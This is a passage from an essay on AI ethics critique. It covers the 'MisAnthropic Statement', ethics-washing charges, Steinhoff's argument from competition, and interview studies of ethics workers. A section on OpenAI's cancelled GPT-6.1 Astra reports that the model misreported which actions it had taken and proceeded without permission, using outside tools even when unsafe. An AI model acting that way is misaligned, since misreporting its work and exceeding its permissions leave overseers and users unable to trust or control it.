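On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that AI capable of building better AI could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories range from safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They include Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life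 Institute, and David Krueger, who reviewed for the institute's index, so the statement and the index are not fully independent criticisms.

The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as a safety company. This makes their charge internal, though they do not use the term "immanent critique". Awkwardly, a company that cared less about safety and said so would escape the charge.

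Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had faced a similar challenge in October, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked why anyone should trust the company. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which building the technology responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for others. Responding earlier to a departing researcher's criticism, a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks.

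A company can join a race it thinks is dangerous without contradicting itself, just as a government can favour general disarmament but refuse to disarm alone. Anthropic has taken roughly this position. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to go public. The timing looks bad, but calling for a global slowdown does not commit a company to slowing down before others do.

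Whether this strategy is sound depends on disputed facts. Anthropic's argument works if others would build self-improving AI about as soon without Anthropic, and if having Anthropic at the frontier makes the result safer. But if its models and fundraising push competitors to go faster, Anthropic is helping to create the danger it cites as its reason for taking part. A critic who could show this would have found a contradiction in the strict sense, and so turned the internal charge into an immanent one.

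Some of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. But if companies copy one another's improvements, they may also copy one another's retreats, as the researchers at GovAI feared. The index shows that four companies weakened their commitments, but it doesn't show that any of them was copying Anthropic.

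The lobbying charge may be more revealing. Anthropic says that it cannot pause alone because only collective action would work, and that the best remedy is for third parties to govern all frontier developers. If it has also worked to weaken rules that would bind everyone, it has helped preserve the lack of collective action that it gives as its excuse for not pausing. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center for AI Safety alleges it has. Calvin's question to Amodei concerned a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately among US lawmakers, and that some safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft bill isn't enough to prove the charge, because a company can oppose one bill and sincerely want another. A critic would need to compare what Anthropic supported with the third-party governance that it recommends.

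### Why a professed norm should bind anyone

All of this assumes that a company ought to follow the norms it professes. On Stahl's account, the reason to follow a norm comes from being committed to it, and a firm that adopts "benefit to humanity" purely for ethics-washing has no such commitment. Specific commitments are harder to escape. A promise binds even someone who makes it insincerely, because other people are entitled to rely on it.

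Sometimes the commitment itself is bad. Suppose a company promises to publish the weights of every model it trains, and then trains one that could help an amateur make a pathogen. It should break the promise, though it would still owe an explanation to the developers who had built their businesses on it. Defenders of Google's revision could say something similar about its pledge not to build weapons, if they believe that democracies will need AI to defend themselves. To answer them, a critic has to argue about weapons, because the fact that Google made the pledge doesn't show that the pledge was good.

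A norm can also be too narrow. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic's policy has, since its first version, focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems. Criminals have already used Anthropic's Claude chatbot in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government. Anthropic says in the policy that it addresses other risks through its rules for users and its research on social effects. But if Khlaaf is right, a critic who persuaded Anthropic to fully restore its old commitment to pause would not have addressed these harms.

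## Explaining the gap between principles and conduct

A critic who has found a gap between a company's principles and its conduct still has to explain it. If the company's leaders are lying about their principles, exposing them may be enough to close the gap. If competition forces them to break the principles, honest leaders would break them too.

### Two claims in the ethics-washing charge

The most common explanation is ethics-washing. Wagner (2018) argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* that companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. His example is a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. A hospital trust had given DeepMind the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for this.

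The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of the 52 experts who wrote the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, made a similar charge. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he wrote that ethics debates were serving as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", though he still considered the guidelines the best in the world. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, 23 of the experts came from companies. The final text contains neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable", after industry representatives pushed for deletions. Metzinger also told university leaders that companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation, Times Higher Education reported.

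The charge combines the claim that ethics talk is insincere with the claim that it serves to keep regulation away. Either can be true without the other, since sincere ethics staff can give legislators a reason to wait, and a cynical company's ethics board may fail to delay any laws. Proving insincerity requires knowing what people believed, which outsiders can rarely find out. For the second claim, critics can examine lobbying and who changed which draft. The deletions from the EU guidelines are evidence of this kind, but they only show industry weakening a voluntary document, not delaying a law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, so any delay was temporary.

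Wagner is cautious about the first claim, and says that many proponents of ethical approaches think long and hard about them. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activism and academia and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics, so a single motive is unlikely to explain them all. Wagner's own test avoids motives. He asks whether a company:

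- involves outsiders early and regularly
- accepts independent oversight
- explains its decisions
- keeps a stable list of standards that it can justify
- treats ethics as an addition to human rights and never as a substitute
- says what happens when its commitments conflict with the law

Google's unexplained removal of its pledge on surveillance would do badly on the fourth point, whatever the company's reasons were.

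Critics can also take the charge too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against trivialising ethics by equating it with ethics boards and self-governance schemes. Someone who calls a company's principles a sham usually thinks the company has wronged somebody, which is itself an ethical judgement. If she dismisses ethics along with the ethics board, she can no longer say what is wrong with the sham. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, agrees with critics that tech ethics enables ethics-washing, but he sees tech ethics as a contest over what ethics requires and who gets to define it, which critics can still win.

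### Ethics work inside companies

An immanent critic can assume that a company's executives mean what they publish and would welcome regulation, just as the critic in the labour contract example assumed that everyone kept the bargain. She then asks whether a company organised like theirs can live up to its principles. If it can't, more sincere executives would change little.

Some of the best evidence comes from the period before companies published safety frameworks. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. The ethics workers' colleagues were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but trouble usually started when an ethical concern threatened a product launch. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, product managers controlled the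 time and money, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after they had trained a model. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

Companies also judged employees by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethical improvements were hard to express in those terms. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than acting on it, but he never saw any. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee left his job because he expected to be the one who had to stop a launch, with nobody to protect him if he did.

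Ali and colleagues call the gap between principles and conduct "decoupling": a company's policies, daily practices and results diverge. They reject ethics-washing as too simple an explanation, because ethics workers sometimes succeeded by finding allies or by presenting fairness as a matter of product quality. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics".

These findings raise a difficulty for immanent critique, because norms in Stahl's sense depend on people recognising one another's right to criticise. The ethics workers could give advice, but few of their colleagues seem to have recognised a right to delay a launch. This suggests that the norm people enforced was to ship on time, and that the published principles were not yet norms of the practice. A critic would have to rely on weaker signs of recognition, such as some product teams' defensive reactions to ethical criticism.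 Those teams would have had less reason to be defensive if they had seen no merit in the criticism.

Many people declined to be interviewed, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may be unusual. The findings also fit two explanations. Several interviewees thought leaders could solve much of the problem by requiring early ethics reviews and giving reviewers real authority, which would make it a management failure. But if a company that did this would fall too far behind its rivals, the cause is competition. Interviews with employees can't easily show which explanation is right.

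### Steinhoff's argument

Steinhoff (2023), in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, argues that competition is to blame for the gap between companies' principles and their conduct. He accepts the charge of ethics-washing but considers it incomplete. Companies present ethics as compatible with business, and Google has told customers that "values-based AI is good for your business". The field of business ethics has assumed for about a century that education, incentives and better organisation can reconcile business with morality, and Steinhoff sees the companies' claim as the latest version of this idea.

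Following Marx, he then defines capital as value that a firm invests in producing commodities so that it can sell them for more than it invested. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′, where M is the money invested, C is the commodities and M′ is the larger sum they sell for. The firm has to keep doing this because its rivals do, and a firm that takes too little of the market eventually closes. Marx called these pressures "coercive laws". They apply to a firm whatever its owner's values are, and whether it sells soap, missiles or AI.

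Steinhoff concludes that any money or time a firm spends on ends other than profit weakens it against its rivals. To reconcile business with ethics, a firm would have to accept being less profitable, which competition prevents. He argues that AI ethics therefore cannot achieve its aim of reconciling the two, and he calls this a contradiction "immanent to AI ethics". He does not call his argument an immanent critique, but it has that form because he judges the field by an aim it set itself.

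Steinhoff cites the free-market economist Milton Friedman to show that one need not be a Marxist to reach this conclusion. Friedman argued in 1970 that an executive who exercises "social responsibility" must be acting against his employers' interests, or else the phrase is mere rhetoric. Steinhoff infers that a critic of capitalism and one of its leading defenders agree that ethics and capital are incompatible.

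They agree less than this suggests. Friedman argued that executives should not spend shareholders' money on social causes, which would have had little point if competition already made such spending impossible. In the same essay, he wanted executives to respect the law and ethical custom while pursuing profit.

In the last step, Steinhoff explains why companies support work that cannot succeed. He borrows Cecilia Rikap's idea of a subordinated innovation network, in which a dominant company steers research at universities and smaller firms and then takes most of the benefit. Google, for example, had published research with 3,397 other organisations by 2019 but shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications. Steinhoff believes that AI ethics researchers form a similar network. They have to earn a living, and a researcher who concludes that business and ethics can't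 be reconciled undermines her own project and perhaps her funding. It is easier to accept that the two are compatible and look for improvements within that limit. Companies can then use the results to answer criticism without changing how they make money.

### Does competition rule out ethics?

Steinhoff says that ethics is incompatible with capital "by definition", but his definition is only that firms invest in order to make more money, which doesn't rule out acting ethically as well. He also needs the factual premise that competition is so intense that no firm can afford to do anything ethical at a cost to itself. That is probably false of very profitable companies, which can absorb such costs for years. It also fits poorly with Rikap's theory, which is about monopolies. Steinhoff can reply that these monopolies compete fiercely with one another in AI, but how fiercely they compete needs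 to be investigated case by case.

Some ethical conduct is also profitable, for instance when customers want a product they can trust. The contradiction therefore applies only to conduct that costs a company more than it earns. This claim is narrower than Steinhoff's, but it still covers many of the most important promises, such as to stop training a powerful model.

A law can change what competition forces firms to do. In *Capital*, Marx mentions 26 Staffordshire pottery firms that petitioned for legislation in 1863. They deplored the long hours that children worked, but said that competition prevented them from fixing the problem by agreement. If a law binds every firm, an employer who treats children decently no longer loses business to one who doesn't. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument when it says it cannot usefully pause alone. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic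 and OpenAI joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Steinhoff mentions the economist John Maynard Keynes's view that governments must restrain capitalism, but he doesn't consider whether regulation could remove the contradiction. If it could, the contradiction would come from relying on voluntary ethics under competition, and companies could make AI for profit without it. The second ethics-washing claim would then be more serious, because a company that used ethics talk to hold off regulation would be blocking what could let it keep its principles. Steinhoff could answer that a national law does not bind foreign rivals, and that companies can spend their profits on weakening it. Both points are reasonable, but they are about politics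 and don't follow from the definition of capital.

His evidence is limited. He describes the paper as theoretical and uses his own interviews mainly as background. He discusses two cases that a 2020 white paper from the University of California, Berkeley had praised as ethics put into practice. One is OpenAI's decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse. By 2023 staged release had not become standard, and companies were rushing to release rivals to ChatGPT. The other is Microsoft's AETHER committee, through which employees could raise ethical concerns. The committee survived, but in early 2023 Microsoft laid off its Ethics and Society team, which had worked on turning principles into product design. A Microsoft vice president had told the team that the priority was to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

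In these cases, ethics gave way to commercial pressure, but they don't show that it had to. They offer even less support for the last step of the argument. Steinhoff gives no example of a large company profiting from the results of ethics research, and the patent figures cover all of Google's research, not just its ethics research. The theory may also be too easy to confirm, because it can attribute a company's decision to drop its ethics work to market pressure and a decision to keep it to the work's usefulness to capital. Steinhoff needs to say what a company could do that would count against his theory.

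### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI may have supplied a counterexample in September 2026. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, after its own researchers raised concerns during testing, according to the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to press on without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

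OpenAI held back a more capable product shortly before its release, which counts against the claim that companies always put a launch ahead of ethics. Its safety researchers had the kind of influence that the ethics workers in the interview study lacked. The decision also followed a summer of reports about misbehaving AI systems, so people may have been learning from a crisis, as Jaeggi hopes they will.

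The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI acted against its commercial interests. An agent that misreports its own actions is a poor product, and many of those harmed would have been paying customers. OpenAI may also have given up fairly little. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. OpenAI also expected its future models to be more capable still. Steinhoff could therefore accept the case and keep the narrower claim.

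A harder test would be a model that customers want and that mainly harms other people, when a rival is about to take the market. If companies repeatedly held back such models without a law requiring it, competition would have to be weaker than Steinhoff thinks. If they kept their principles only when they had little to lose, he would be largely right. One decision can refute a claim about what companies always do, but it is weak evidence of what they usually do when they have a lot to lose.

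### Other views of what AI ethics is for

Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, partly blames the kind of ethics that companies borrow from universities. Lists of principles are easy to misuse because they are detached from particular situations. Van Maanen cites an American commission on medical and behavioural research in the 1970s, whose members came from very different backgrounds. They usually agreed about specific cases but began to disagree when they turned to general principles.

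Van Maanen therefore wants critics to start with politics. Drawing on the philosopher Raymond Geuss, he tells them to ask who does what to whom and for whose benefit, when to act, and what makes the existing arrangement seem legitimate. He adds his own question of whom to work with. One of his examples is the environmental damage caused by Amazon's smart speakers. Even if a critic persuaded Amazon to stop making them, Google or another company would take its place, so the critic has to decide whether to target the company or the market.

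This is close to Steinhoff's conclusion, but van Maanen's critic reaches it by studying the industry. The approach's weakness is that knowing who benefits does not settle whether the benefit is unjust. A published principle, however vague, is at least a standard the company has already accepted.

Some philosophers hold that AI ethics is already a critical theory, since it aims to change society as well as diagnose it, and its principles are ultimately about power. On this view, a company that promises transparency is promising people the power to find out how it uses their data and to do something about it. A promise of fairness concerns the power that some people have over others. This reading helps an immanent critic by making vague principles more specific. For example, a company that publishes an explanation nobody can act on has not provided transparency in this sense. But researchers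 who study power can still depend on funding from the companies that hold it, so Steinhoff's worry remains.

Maile, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work*, are more hopeful about companies themselves. They start from virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than on rules or consequences, and they distinguish the values a company states from those its employees act on. In 2021 and 2022 they interviewed 30 employees of five technology businesses in Britain. Most knew their company's values well and said these guided their work. The researchers concluded that values take hold when people at all levels set an example, when the stated values describe how the company really works, and when employees share them. Some employees said that a value of challenging the status quo made it easier to question decisions.

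If this is right, a critic can sometimes close the gap by strengthening values that employees already act on. But one graduate recruit dismissed the values as "corporate garb", and a company founder called them "corporatey things". The researchers relied on employees' accounts without checking them against the companies' conduct, and they recruited the companies through senior directors and human resources staff. Several participants also said that people who don't share the values tend to leave, so the agreement among those who stay is partly a result of selection.

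Ali and colleagues heard a much less positive account around the same time, probably because they spoke mainly to people whose job was to raise objections to products. Most of the values Maile and colleagues' participants discussed, such as teamwork and putting the customer first, rarely require a company to give up a launch. A company could follow them completely and still harm people who are neither its employees nor its customers.
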